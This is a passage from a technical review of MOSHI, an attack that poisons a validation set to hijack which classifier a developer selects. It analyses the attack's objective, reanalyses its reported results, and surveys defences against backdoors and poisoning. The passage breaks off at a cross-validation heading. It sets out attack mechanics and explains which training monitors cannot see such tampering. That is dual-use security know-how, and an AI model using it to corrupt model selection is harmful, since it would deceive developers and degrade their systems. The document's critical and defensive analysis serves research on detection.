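The HVAE starts with random weights and goes through the known data many times. For each example, it begins with the same steps as an ordinary VAE. The encoder compresses the example, the decoder rebuilds it, and the program computes the reconstruction loss and the KL divergence.

The program then draws random noise from the normal distribution and decodes it into a new sample. It runs this sample through every candidate, or every surrogate in the black-box case, and combines their losses into the hijacking cost. (The published pseudocode doesn't show the label of the new sample, but the candidates' losses can't be computed without one.) Finally, the program puts the three quantities into a single objective,

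$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HVAE}} = \left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} - H\right)^2,$$

and adjusts the generator's weights slightly to make it smaller.

This loop changes only the generator. The candidates stay fixed, but the program has to compute how a small change in a pixel would alter each candidate's loss, so the method needs either the trained parameters or surrogates. A large grid also takes a lot of computation, because every step involves all the candidates, 180 of them in the digit task.

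After training, the attacker needs only the decoder, which can turn fresh noise into as many samples as the attacker wants for replacing all or part of the validation set. Changing the hijack metric changes how much weight each candidate gets, so an attacker who switches from latency to energy generally has to train a new generator.

### What the squared objective rewards

Petrucci and colleagues describe training as lowering the reconstruction loss and the divergence while maximizing the hijacking cost, but the formula doesn't quite do that. The explanation below is an interpretation of the formula, not a result from their experiments.

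A square can't be negative, so the objective is smallest when the quantity in brackets is zero. This happens when the hijacking cost equals the sum of the other two terms. Suppose that sum is 5. A cost of 1.83 gives an objective of about 10, and a cost of 5 gives 0. A cost of 8, which means more damage to the unwanted candidates, gives 9. The direction of training follows from the gradient,

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{HVAE}} = 2\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} - H\right)\nabla\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} - H\right).$$

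When the cost is below the balance point, the first bracket is positive and training works as described. Above that point, the bracket is negative, so training instead lowers the cost and allows worse reconstructions.

The square may be there to limit how damaging the samples become, although Petrucci and colleagues give no reason for it. Without it, the objective would have no minimum, because log loss has no upper limit. Training could keep lowering the objective by producing more and more damaging samples, and the reconstruction loss would hardly matter.

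The squared objective doesn't keep the samples realistic, and the finished ones look little like the originals. The objective is zero whenever the hijacking cost equals the other terms, whether both sides are 1 or 100, so a generator can reach the minimum with accurate images and modest damage or with terrible images and enormous damage. Petrucci and colleagues plot only one training run, for the digit models, in which the reconstruction loss and the hijacking cost follow the same trend. They attribute this to a conflict between the two aims, since samples that sway the selection stop looking like real digits. The squared objective may also explain the trend, because it rewards keeping the cost equal to the other terms. The plot doesn't show actual values, so it can't settle the question.

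The balance also depends on whether the code averages or sums the reconstruction loss over pixels. A loss that averages 0.1 per pixel becomes 78.4 when summed over all 784 pixels. Leaving the divergence aside, training would push the hijacking cost toward 0.1 with averaging and 78.4 with summing. A hijacking cost of 0.1 would barely affect a ranking, while one of 78.4 would outweigh the clean examples left in the set. Someone who reimplemented the attack from the formula alone could therefore get quite different results from the Padua group's.

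### The target's own loss doesn't count

The target has a weight of 0, so its loss doesn't enter the hijacking cost, and the generator gets no direct reward for samples on which the target has a low loss. In the three-model example, where the target is the slowest model, losses of 4, 3 and 2 give a cost of 1.83, and the target is selected. If the target's loss rises from 2 to 9, the cost is still 1.83, but the target now ranks last and the 20 ms model is selected.

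Averaging causes another mismatch. With losses of 9, 1 and 2, the cost rises to 3.17, yet the 20 ms model wins again. The target is selected only if it beats every rival separately (the inequality in section 2), but the average can be high even when one rival has a lower loss than the target. The graded weights make this failure less serious when that rival is almost as good for the attacker. If the slowest model takes 30 ms and a 29 ms model wins instead, the attacker loses very little.

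So the attack relies on the target being harmed less than its rivals by samples designed to harm the rivals. This can happen when the target is a network that has learned almost nothing. Such a network may give each of the ten digits a probability of about 0.1 whatever the image, so its log loss is about 2.30 on any sample. A well-trained network can be confidently wrong about a strange image, and if it gives the requested digit a probability of only 0.001, its loss is 6.91. On a validation set full of meaningless images, the untrained network could therefore have the lower loss and be selected, even without any fine-tuning of the samples.

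This would help an attacker who wants worse accuracy, because the least accurate candidate has often learned very little. It would also help an attacker who wants a slow model if the deepest networks on the grid are the ones that failed to train. It would not help promote a slow model that is accurate and confident, the kind of switch a clean test set would be least likely to reveal.

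## What the MOSHI experiments show

In the Padua group's experiments, MOSHI almost always changed which model was selected, but it was much less reliable at making that model slow or energy-intensive. When the group attacked the full grids, latency or energy use rose noticeably only in the digit task, where the selected model also had 21 times the loss of the one that would have been selected without the attack.

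### Three tasks and their grids

The group attacked model selection in three classification tasks. The largest was MNIST. The other two were CIFAR-10, which has photos in ten classes, and Speech Commands, which has one-second recordings of 35 spoken words.

| Task | Candidates | What varied | Smaller sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 180 feedforward networks | 1 to 10 layers; 32, 64 or 128 neurons per layer; six learning rates | 6 sets of 30, 18 sets of 10 |
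| CIFAR-10 | 42 DenseNets, a type of image network | 2 to 8 blocks; 128, 256 or 512 neurons in a late layer; two learning rates | 2 sets of 21, 6 sets of 7 |
| Speech Commands | 16 convolutional networks | 2, 4, 6 or 8 layers; 128 or 256 neurons in a late layer; two learning rates | 2 sets of 8, 4 sets of 4 |

The smaller sets are slices of the full grid. In one kind, all candidates share a learning rate, and in the other they also share a width, so only depth varies. The group attacked each set as if the developer had trained only those models. This gives 41 sets, and the group attacked each one with both white-box and black-box knowledge, using up to four hijack metrics. The energy simulator didn't work on the speech networks, so the total is 314 attacks.

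The 314 attacks are not independent trials, because the sets overlap and reuse the same trained networks. Petrucci and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. They say they trained 472 models, including surrogates, but their figures for the three tasks (360, 84 and 32) add up to 476.

In the main experiments the attacker replaced the whole validation set with generated samples. Other experiments mixed generated and real samples.

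### What counts as a success

The group measures each attack with an effectiveness score. Let $E(c)$ be the property the attacker wants to increase, $c^*$ the model that wins on the clean validation set and $\tilde{c}$ the model that wins on the poisoned one. The score is

$$\text{ESF} = \frac{E(\tilde{c}) - E(c^*)}{\max_{c} E(c) - E(c^*)}.$$

Suppose the model that would win on clean validation data takes 10 ms to answer and the slowest candidate takes 30 ms. The score is 1 if the attack promotes the slowest candidate, 0.5 if it promotes a 20 ms model, 0 if it doesn't change the selection, and −0.1 if it promotes an 8 ms model.

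The score can't exceed 1, but it has no lower limit. If the rightful winner already takes 28 ms and the attack promotes a 10 ms model, the score is −9. A few such cases can pull an average far below zero. If the rightful winner is the slowest model, the attack can't succeed.

The success rate is a cruder measure because it counts any score above zero as a success. On the full CIFAR-10 grid, the black-box latency attack led to the selection of a model that took 1.001 times as long as the one that would have been selected without the attack. This counts as a success, although a 0.1% difference could easily be timing noise.

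It is even easier for the attacker to succeed when the goal is worse accuracy. Without poisoning, the model with the lowest validation loss would be selected, so the selection of any other model counts as a success, even the one with the second-lowest loss.

### How often the attack succeeded

The preprint's headline success rate of 75.42% is the unweighted average of 66 percentages from two tables, one table for each level of knowledge. A percentage based on a single set counts as much as one based on 18. Counting attacks instead gives a higher rate of 82.8% (260 successes out of 314). MNIST accounts for most of them.

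| Attack aimed at | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Speech Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher loss | 50 of 50 | 17 of 18 | 14 of 14 |
| Higher latency | 46 of 50 | 9 of 18 | 6 of 14 |
| Higher simulated energy | 46 of 50 | 10 of 18 | not tested |
| More active neurons | 48 of 50 | 12 of 18 | 2 of 14 |

(For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the group judged the attacks in the last row by simulated energy, not by the neuron count.)

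The top row shows that an attacker who controls only the validation set can change which properly trained model the developer keeps, in grids of four candidates as well as 180. This is not very surprising when the attacker replaces the entire set. MOSHI succeeded in 81 of 82 attacks, but picking a candidate at random would also miss the rightful winner most of the time, and would be expected to count as a success in about 73.

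The other rows are a better test of whether the attacker can steer the choice. For latency and energy, replacing the rightful winner with a random model from the grid would succeed whenever that model was slower or used more energy. If the winner were in the middle of the range, that would happen about half the time, which is close to the results on CIFAR-10. The MNIST rates are much higher, but if the best digit classifier was a shallow network, most of the alternatives were slower anyway. Neither paper reports how the rightful winners ranked on latency or energy, so the success rates don't show whether the attacker steered the choice or only disrupted it.

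Black-box attacks, which used surrogates, worked about as well as white-box attacks, which used the real candidates. The black-box attacks succeeded in 129 of 157 cases and the white-box attacks in 131 of 157. Petrucci and colleagues take this as a sign that the samples transfer well between models. The result is useful to an attacker who knows the architectures and the training data. It would be less impressive if almost any strange data had the same effect, because there would then be little to transfer.

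The preprint's text reports better results than its tables in two places. It reports perfect success in 22 of 33 white-box cases and 23 of 33 black-box cases, whereas the tables show 20 and 18. It also states that the attack on accuracy changed the selection in every instance, but one CIFAR-10 entry in the black-box tables is 83.3%, or five sets out of six.

Petrucci had earlier reported a success rate of "up to 98.6%" in his thesis, which is higher than any of these averages. The thesis covered only energy on the two image tasks. In the preprint's tables, attacks on simulated energy succeeded in 56 of 68 cases (82%). The thesis figure is a best case, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

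### How much damage it did

Petrucci and colleagues measured the damage by dividing the promoted model's value on the attacked property by the value for the model that would have won without the attack. They did this only for the full grids, with the whole validation set replaced. A ratio above 1 means the attacker gained something. Where two numbers appear below, the first is white-box and the second black-box. The MNIST ratios are the same for both.

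| Attack aimed at | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Speech Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher loss | 21.27 | 1.120 / 1.180 | 4.136 / 2.319 |
| Higher latency | 3.818 | 0.769 / 1.001 | 0.797 / 0.797 |
| Higher simulated energy | 1.244 | 1.009 / 1.009 | not tested |
| More active neurons | 6.293 | 1.027 / 1.027 | 0.629 / 0.810 |

The abstract reports an average latency increase of 83.33%. It comes from the six latency ratios:

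$$\frac{3.818 + 3.818 + 0.769 + 1.001 + 0.797 + 0.797}{6} = 1.8333.$$

The whole increase is due to MNIST. The other four ratios average 0.841, so on photos and speech the latency attack promoted models that were 16% faster on average.

The "88.30% decrease in generalization capabilities" is calculated from losses, not accuracies, which neither paper reports. The six loss ratios average 8.549, and $1 - 1/8.549$ is 0.8830. MNIST's ratio of 21.27, counted twice, dominates this average too. Converting each ratio to a percentage decrease before averaging would have given 58%. The 88.30% is also not comparable with the headline latency percentage, which the group calculated by subtracting 1 from the average ratio. That formula would give a 755% increase in loss, while the generalization formula would give 45% for latency.

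The abstract's figure for the increase in energy is "up to 105.85%", but this is an average, not a maximum. It is based on the mean of ten ratios (2.0585), four for simulated energy and six for active neurons. The simulated energy ratios average 1.1265, an increase of 12.65%, and the active neuron ratios average 2.6798, an increase of 167.98%. The 12.65% is the better estimate because a neuron count isn't energy. Nearly all of that increase also comes from MNIST. On CIFAR-10, simulated energy rose by 0.9%.

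Outside MNIST, the full-grid attacks on latency, energy and active neurons produced ten ratios. The largest was 1.027, and five were below 1, meaning that the attack led to a model that scored lower on the targeted metric than the one the developer would have chosen without it. These results are weak evidence that MOSHI can raise a developer's operating costs unnoticed.

Petrucci and colleagues observe that larger and more diverse grids give the attacker more options. The results are consistent with this, since the attack did the most damage on MNIST, which had the most candidates. But the three tasks also differ in their data and type of network, so comparing them can't show that grid size was the cause.

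### The speech results

Petrucci and colleagues acknowledge that the attack did poorly on speech. They say it failed to produce samples that could hijack model selection, perhaps because their generator was poorly suited to sequences such as audio. They suggest trying a generator designed for sound.

The poisoned samples changed which model was selected in all 14 attacks aimed at higher loss. In the white-box attack on the full grid, the promoted model had about four times the loss of the model that would have been selected without the attack. Attempts to promote a more computationally demanding model mostly failed.

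Another possible explanation is the grid itself. If the best speech network already had one of the highest latencies and active neuron counts, choosing almost any other network would lower both, and a better generator wouldn't help much. This would fit the latency ratios of 0.797 and the neuron ratios of 0.629 and 0.810. It would also explain why some of the effectiveness scores for active neurons were strongly negative, since the score divides by the gap between the rightful winner's count and the maximum, which would be small. Checking this would require each candidate's clean loss, latency and active neuron count.

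### One digit classifier won every time

Petrucci and colleagues note that, on the full MNIST grid, the attack promoted the same model whatever the hijack metric was. The four ratios in the MNIST column therefore all describe one network. It had 21.27 times the rightful winner's loss, took 3.818 times as long and used 1.244 times as much simulated energy, so an attacker who wanted only a slow digit classifier also got one with a much higher loss.

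That is hard to reconcile with the conference version, in which Pajola and colleagues write that the experiments show a "negligible impact on model classification performance", except when the attacker aims at generalization. If the latency attack on MNIST promoted the same network as the attack on accuracy, its impact on classification was not negligible. The statement may hold for CIFAR-10, where even the attack on accuracy raised the loss by only 12% or 18%. For speech, neither paper gives the loss of the models that the latency attack promoted.

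The group probably trained a separate generator for each of the four hijack metrics, and on the full MNIST grid the choice of metric made no difference to the result. The preprint leaves some doubt because it lists 50 generators for MNIST, one for each set at each level of knowledge. Taken literally, that count means the metrics shared generators, so the same model would have won under every metric by construction. The CIFAR-10 ratios suggest otherwise. If the metrics had shared a generator there, the different loss ratios of 1.120 and 1.180 would mean that the white-box and black-box attacks promoted two different models. But the two attacks have the same ratios for energy and active neurons to three decimal places, which is unlikely for different models.

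Comparing the loss, latency and energy of the models promoted by each of the four attacks, grid by grid, could show whether the metric matters elsewhere. If the attacker is steering the selection, the latency attack should tend to promote slower models than the other three. The published ratios cover only the property each attack targeted.

### Did an untrained network win?

Section 3 described how a network that has learned almost nothing could be selected when the validation images are meaningless. The MNIST loss ratio is consistent with this, but neither paper reports the absolute losses that would confirm it.

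With equal probabilities for all ten digits, the log loss is $\ln 10 = 2.303$, and an untrained network usually starts out near this value, as TensorFlow explains in its introductory tutorial. If such a network won on the poisoned set, the rightful winner's loss must have been

$$\frac{2.303}{21.27} = 0.108.$$

A loss of 0.108 is plausible for a good digit classifier, but so are other values. A small network in the tutorial notebook *Tennsorflow Hello world* reached 0.080 on the test images, with an accuracy of 97.5%. If the best of the 180 candidates also had a loss of 0.080, the promoted network's loss would be about 1.69, which would mean it had learned something.

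The promoted model had over six times as many active neurons as the model that would have won without poisoning, so its neurons can't all be inactive. It could be a deep network whose weights barely changed from their random starting values, for example because its learning rate was too small. Such a network can have many active neurons and still give nearly the same answer to every image. If half the neurons were active in a network with ten layers of 128, the count would be 640. If 40% were active in a trained two-layer network of the same width, the count would be about 102, which gives a ratio of 6.3. These activity levels are invented, but they show that a barely trained deep network could explain the count. A much deeper network would also be slower.

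The same explanation doesn't work for CIFAR-10. If the promoted network had a loss of 2.303, the network that should have been selected would have had a loss of 1.95 or more. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right class, which is barely better than guessing and far too poor for the best of 42 DenseNets. Perhaps every DenseNet on the grid trained reasonably well, leaving no very bad candidate to promote. If so, the difference between a 21-fold and a 1.2-fold increase in loss reflects the two grids more than the samples.

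### Replacing part of the validation set

Petrucci and colleagues also compared full replacement with poisoning rates of 10%, 20%, 50% and 80%. On the two image tasks, they found no clear advantage in replacing the whole validation set and concluded that the attack can work with a smaller share. White-box attacks were stronger at these partial rates, whereas the attacker's level of knowledge had made no real difference under full replacement. The speech results were erratic.

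This is the more realistic setting, but the group plotted these results only for the smaller sets, which contain at most 30 candidates. Candidates that share a learning rate may be closer together than those on a full grid, and closing a smaller gap takes less poison. The results therefore don't show that 10% poison is enough to promote the bad digit classifier from all 180 candidates. They also don't show the rate at which the attack stops working, since 10% was the lowest tested.

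If that digit classifier really had a loss of 2.303 on everything, promoting it with 10% poison would be hard. The rightful winner, with a loss of 0.108 on the remaining 90%, would need an average loss $L$ on the generated samples that satisfies

$$0.9 \times 0.108 + 0.1\,L > 2.303,$$

so $L$ would have to exceed 22. The network would have to give the requested label a probability of less than about three in ten billion, on average. A generator might still find such samples. Success at 10% on the full grid would be much better evidence for carefully made samples than success at 100%, where an average loss above 2.303 is enough.

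### The missing comparison with plain noise

The finished samples look almost nothing like real data. Petrucci and colleagues show two for each task, with their labels, and say they bear "little to no resemblance" to the originals. An image labelled 1 is not recognisable as a 1. So these experiments don't show that MOSHI can change a selection with samples that look real.

The experiments also don't show whether the generator was necessary. Neither paper includes the obvious control, which is to replace the validation set with randomly labelled noise images and see which model is selected. A second control could keep the real images and shuffle their labels. In the attack on architecture search from section 1, random mislabelling did more damage than the crafted images, so such a comparison can change the conclusion.

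In theory, both controls favour a network that has learned nothing. Suppose the labels are spread evenly over the ten digits and have no connection with the images. If a model gives the digits probabilities $p_0, \dots, p_9$ for some image, its expected loss on that image is

$$-\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9} \ln p_k \;\ge\; \ln 10,$$

and the two sides are equal only when all ten probabilities are 0.1. No candidate can expect to beat the equal-probability network on such a set. Confident models do badly on it. A network that gives its favourite digit a probability of 0.99 has an expected loss of at least 6.1. If the MNIST grid contained an equal-probability network, an attacker who replaced the whole validation set could probably have promoted it by shuffling the labels, without training a generator.

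The size of the margin on noise images would depend on how confident trained networks are about noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested a three-layer digit classifier of the same general type as those in the MOSHI grid. It gave its top prediction an average probability of 91% on Gaussian noise and 83% on uniform noise. With random labels, those figures imply average losses of at least 4.2 and 3.6, well above 2.303. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) similarly reports that an ordinary MNIST network classified most random images with a confidence between 0.9 and 1.

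Other work makes the outcome less certain. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant answer. For a classifier, this is roughly how often each class occurred in training, so for MNIST it is close to equal probabilities. Kang, Setlur and colleagues saw this across eight data sets, and in digit classifiers as they rotated the images further. Their finding is compatible with that of Hendrycks and Gimpel, who also found lower confidence on noise than on real digits, although it was still high. But if most of the 180 candidates' predictions drifted far enough, their losses on noise would cluster just above 2.303. The winner would then depend on small differences and luck, and might not be the network that MOSHI promoted.

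Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs. MOSHI's samples may be another, since training pushes the generator towards images on which the candidates have high losses. This is a reason to expect the samples to have a larger effect than noise, particularly at low poisoning rates.

The comparison would take little compute, since Pajola and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single consumer graphics card. They also link to public code. Someone repeating the MNIST attack would need to save the clean loss, latency and energy of every candidate, then add noise and shuffled labels at each poisoning rate. Nobody appears to have published this comparison or an independent replication of MOSHI.

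## What training monitors miss and other checks can catch

The MOSHI experiments measured how the attack changed which model was selected, but not whether a developer would have noticed. Petrucci and colleagues call the attack "imperceptible" because they claim that training shows no anomaly, the selected model performs about as well as the one that would have been selected without the attack, and the tampering raises no suspicion. The claim about training is true for hold-out selection. The claim about performance depends on what the attacker wants, and the group's own samples count against the claim about suspicion. Pajola and colleagues left this argument out of the conference version.

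### What training monitors inspect

Defences against poisoning mostly look for tampered training data or for its effects on the model. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Nearly 60% of the defences examine or repair a finished model, and 33% intervene during training. Very few rely only on checking the data before training starts.

Some monitors examine the training examples. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, describe two methods that run each example through the network and compare the activations of its hidden neurons. The spectral-signatures method finds a direction along which poisoned examples tend to differ from clean ones. Activation clustering groups the activations within each class and flags small, tight groups. Neither method can detect MOSHI's attack, because the attacker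 doesn't alter any training examples.

Other monitors track the training loss. Backdoored examples often reach a low loss unusually early, and Anti-Backdoor Learning uses this to isolate them and make the network unlearn them. Several methods in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) instead limit the influence of training examples with high or inconsistent losses. MOSHI's generator is designed to produce samples with high losses, but no candidate model trains on them, so they don't affect the training loss.

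A third thing to watch is each example's gradient, which determines how the example changes the weights during training. Differentially private training limits how far any one example can move the weights, and *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) lists "gradient shaping" among the techniques that reduce the effect of outliers. These limits don't apply to validation examples, because validation examples don't change the weights.

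Monitors of the finished model check its weights or behaviour for signs of a backdoor. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the model give that label. An unusually small change suggests a planted trigger. In MOSHI, every candidate model is trained on clean data, so none has a planted trigger and any alarm would be false.

The same reasoning covers monitors that don't exist yet. Everything that training produces for candidate $c$, from the loss curve to the final weights, depends only on the training set $S$, the hyperparameters $c$ and the random seed $r$:

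$$R_c = f(S, c, r).$$

The validation set $V$ doesn't appear in this formula. If a monitor uses only $R_c$ and the training data, then

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid V \text{ tampered}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid V \text{ clean}).$$

A monitor that raises a false alarm in 5% of clean runs will also raise one in 5% of attacked runs. (Early stopping is an exception, because it uses validation scores to decide when training ends.)

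However, many developers also plot the validation loss next to the training loss after each pass through the data. The validation curve depends on $V$, so heavy tampering could make it look odd while the candidates are still training.

### How well the selected model performs

Petrucci and colleagues write that the selected model "reveals no evidence of the attack" because its loss stays close to that of an honestly selected model. Their claim can't be true when the attacker wants to lower accuracy, since that attack succeeds only if the loss rises.

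The claim can be true when the attacker wants a slow or power-hungry model and the grid contains one that is also accurate. But MOSHI's weights depend only on the hijack metric, so it favors a slow network that learned nothing as much as an equally slow one that classifies well. On the full MNIST grid, the latency attack promoted the same poor classifier as the accuracy attack, so a clean accuracy test would probably have exposed it.

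### Whether people would notice the samples

Petrucci and colleagues say a weakness of their attack is that its samples don't resemble real data. They suggest that a defence like MagNet, which detects or corrects manipulated inputs before they reach a network, might catch the samples, but they didn't test one. They also expect that later attacks could produce more realistic samples and get past such defences.

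People are good at spotting poisoned images that have wrong labels. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) recruited 48 inspectors from data-labelling companies. Each searched a set of 1,000 small photos, 10% of them poisoned by one of 16 attacks. The inspectors caught about 92% of the images with only a wrong label, and about 89% of those with both a wrong label and altered pixels. They missed over 86% of the images with only altered pixels, and wrongly flagged 9% of the clean images.

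MOSHI's published samples should be easier to spot than most of these. A quick look would probably be enough if the attacker had replaced a large share of the set. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a random sample of 50 images has a better than 99% chance of including at least one poisoned image. With just four added images, as in section 2's log-loss example, the chance is about 18%.

Checking every image is more thorough, but it produces many false alarms. If an attacker changed 11 of 1,000 labels, inspectors as accurate as those in the study would find about ten and also flag about 90 correctly labeled images.

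### What the scores show

Tampering can also affect the scores enough for a developer to notice. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that traditional poisoning of training data is less threatening than many people believe. The poisoned model often does much worse on the validation set than on the training set, and this gap can alert the developer.

Weak attacks may not produce a visible gap in accuracy. In one comparison by He and colleagues, an earlier attack reduced an image classifier's accuracy on clean data from 89% to 27% at its strongest setting, but only to 87% at its weakest. They designed their own attack to avoid the gap by making the model fragile instead of inaccurate. On one task, accuracy stayed at 72%, but much smaller changes to an image were enough to fool the model.

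When an attacker poisons the validation set, the models are fine, but the developer sees a gap between training and validation loss and could easily mistake it for overfitting. Switching to smaller networks wouldn't help, because the fault is in the validation data. One clue is that overfitting usually differs between candidate models, whereas heavy tampering can raise the validation loss of nearly all of them, including networks too small to memorise their training data.

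Zeng and colleagues built a defence on a similar effect. A model trained on clean data tends to have a high loss on poisoned data, so their method searches a mixed data set for the split that maximises this loss. In validation-set poisoning, the developer already has such a split, because the training set is clean and the validation set is poisoned.

The gap has to be large if the attacker promotes a very inaccurate model with a small share of poison. Suppose poisoned samples make up a share $\eta$ of the validation set and the remaining clean examples are still representative. Log loss can't be negative, so the promoted model $t$ has a tampered loss of at least $(1-\eta)L(t)$, where $L(t)$ is its clean loss. Because $t$ wins, no other candidate can have a lower tampered loss:

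$$L'(c) \ge L'(t) \ge (1-\eta)\,L(t) \quad \text{for every candidate } c.$$

If the attacker uses 10% poison to promote a digit classifier with a clean loss of 2.303, every candidate's validation loss must be at least 2.07. That would look very strange next to training losses below 0.1. But if the attacker promotes a slow model with a clean loss of 0.09, the minimum is only 0.081, which would look normal.

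This minimum falls to zero when the attacker replaces the whole set, but MOSHI's samples should still raise the losses because the generator is designed to do that. Petrucci and colleagues don't report the candidates' training losses or their losses on the poisoned sets, so the size of the gap in their experiments is unknown.

Heavy tampering can also scramble the ranking. In the invented example from section 1, six classifiers are ranked on the clean and tampered sets, and the two rankings agree on only 8 of 15 pairs, about as many as expected by chance. The best classifier on the clean set comes last on the tampered one. A developer without the clean set could check for such a reversal by scoring all the candidates on another trusted sample.

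Light tampering leaves most of the ranking intact. In section 2, changing two labels was enough to put the slow classifier C ahead of A, but close candidates also swap places by chance.

Another check is to compare the winner's validation loss with its loss on a clean test set. The test loss is normally slightly higher, so a much lower one is suspicious. In the six-classifier example, the winner's loss is 0.71 on the tampered validation set and would be about 0.09 on a clean test set.

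This comparison doesn't work for a network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1, because its loss is 2.303 on any data. It would still be easy to catch, since it gets only about one digit in ten right. A moderate rise in loss, like those on CIFAR-10, is harder to detect, because a developer who tests only the selected model has no other loss to compare it with.

### Telling validation data from training data

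If the developer split the data at random, the validation images should look like the training images. To check this, the developer can train a separate classifier to guess which set an image came from, then test it on images it wasn't trained on, half from each set. If the data hasn't been poisoned, the classifier should be right about half the time.

Suppose the classifier recognises every poisoned image and assigns all the others to the training set. It is then right about all the training images and a share $\eta$ of the validation images, so its accuracy is

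$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta}{2}.$$

A classifier trained to tell validation images from training images would be 100% accurate if the attacker replaced the whole validation set, 55% accurate if 10% of it were poisoned, and 50.2% accurate if four of 1,004 images were poisoned. With 1,000 images to score, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so an accuracy of 55% would be distinguishable from chance but 50.2% would not. The developer could still look at the images that the classifier most confidently assigns to the validation set.

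High accuracy doesn't prove tampering, because some data sets take their validation images from a different source than their training images. The check also can't detect changed labels if the classifier receives only the images.

Another option is a detector for inputs unlike the model's training data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares several such detectors on CIFAR-10 using AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best scores were 0.906 for images fairly similar to CIFAR-10 and 0.939 for very different ones. MOSHI's samples probably count as very different, but neither MOSHI paper tests a detector on them.

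### Which check shows which harm

| Harm | Check that shows it | When the developer could still miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Worse accuracy | Accuracy or loss on a clean test set | The drop is small and the developer tests only the selected model |
| Slower answers | Response time of each candidate on the hardware that will run it | The developer measures only accuracy |
| Higher energy use | Energy use of each candidate on that hardware | The developer measures only accuracy or response time |

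A model can pass every accuracy test and still be slow or use a lot of power. A developer who had timed classifiers A and C from section 2 could reject C without suspecting an attack, because classifying two more images correctly isn't worth taking five times as long.

Energy use needs to be measured directly, because neither response time nor the number of active neurons reliably predicts it. Measuring response time and energy use shows the harm but not its cause, since a model that is slow or uses a lot of energy can also be selected on clean data.

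### When a defence relies on the poisoned set

Tampering with validation data can also weaken defences against other attacks. Many defences need a reference set of examples that the developer believes to be clean. *BhashaGuard* (2026) treats these defences as one of three main families of protection against backdoors. Abad and colleagues assume access to clean held-out data throughout their review and call this "a standard assumption in the literature".

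The validation set is an obvious reference for checking a model for backdoors, because it has labels and the model hasn't trained on it. But if an attacker has poisoned both the training and validation data, this check could miss the backdoor. Such an attacker would be more powerful than MOSHI's, who leaves the training data clean.

In 2022, Zeng and colleagues tested how five defences coped with a contaminated reference set:

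| Defence | What they measured | Clean reference set | Contaminated set | Share contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | Poisoned images found | 99.95% | 3.11% | 1% |
| MNTD | Ability to tell backdoored models from clean ones (AUROC) | 0.999 | 0.628 | 1% |
| Neural Cleanse | How often the backdoor still worked after repair | 18.83% | 62.67% | 3% |
| I-BAU | How often the backdoor still worked after repair | 12.58% | 81.82% | 0.8% |
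| MW-Net | Accuracy after training on data with wrong labels | 91.18% | 81.84% | 20% |

A single poisoned image in the Frequency Detector's 100-image reference set made it worse than deleting images at random, which would find half the poison. MW-Net was much more robust. It still reached 82% accuracy with 20 wrong labels among its 100 reference images, compared with 70% without any defence.

Later work overstates these results. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) write in *SAGE* that the performance of all five defences collapses when less than 1% of the reference set is poisoned. The abstract of the 2022 paper contains nearly the same claim. But the table reports a contamination rate below 1% only for I-BAU, and the MW-Net results come from a rate of 20%.

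Han and colleagues also argue that the reference sets these defences assume are too large to verify reliably. Most of the five defences use 100 or 1,000 examples, and another, De-Pois, uses 10,000 images for CIFAR-10 by default. Since inspectors miss most images with subtly altered pixels, sets of this size are likely to contain some contamination.

A more recent experiment found a gradual decline instead of a collapse. Keenan and colleagues detect backdoored inputs by making many copies of a model with slightly altered weights and recording how the loss on each input varies across the copies. The loss on an ordinary input tends to rise and fall with the losses on trusted examples, but this correlation is weaker for an input with a backdoor trigger. One variant averages the correlations within each class and uses the highest average as its score.

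They then added images with the same trigger to the trusted set of a CIFAR-10 model. The variant's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.988 at 1% contamination, 0.968 at 2% and 0.878 at 5%. At 5%, two other variants fell less, from 0.984 to 0.931 and from 0.968 to 0.908. Averaging over many trusted images may explain why a few bad ones had little effect. The decline at 5% is still serious, because the first variant's chance of misranking a random pair of clean and backdoored inputs rose from 0.3% to 12.2%.

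The experiment shows that a slightly contaminated reference set doesn't always ruin a defence. It doesn't overturn the results of Zeng and colleagues, because it covers one model and one backdoor attack, and its defence is not one of the five they tested.

The kind of contamination matters too. When Keenan and colleagues used images with a different trigger, all three variants kept almost exactly the same AUROC, even at 5% contamination. This suggests a few MOSHI samples might do little harm to such a detector, since they don't contain the backdoor's trigger. Replacing the whole set could do more harm. When the group added strong random noise to every trusted image, the AUROC of the variant that uses class averages fell to 0.717, while the other two stayed above 0.93.

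## Cross-validation, early stopping and automated search under tampered scores

The Padua group tested MOSHI only on hold-out selection over a fixed grid. In that setup, every candidate finishes training before the developer looks at the validation scores, so tampering can change only which finished model the developer keeps. A developer who suspects tampering can score the same candidates on clean data and choose again.

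Many developers use validation scores to decide when to end a training run, which candidates to train further, or which settings to try next. Tampering with those scores can then change the models themselves, and the best candidate may never finish training or even start it.

### Cross-validation

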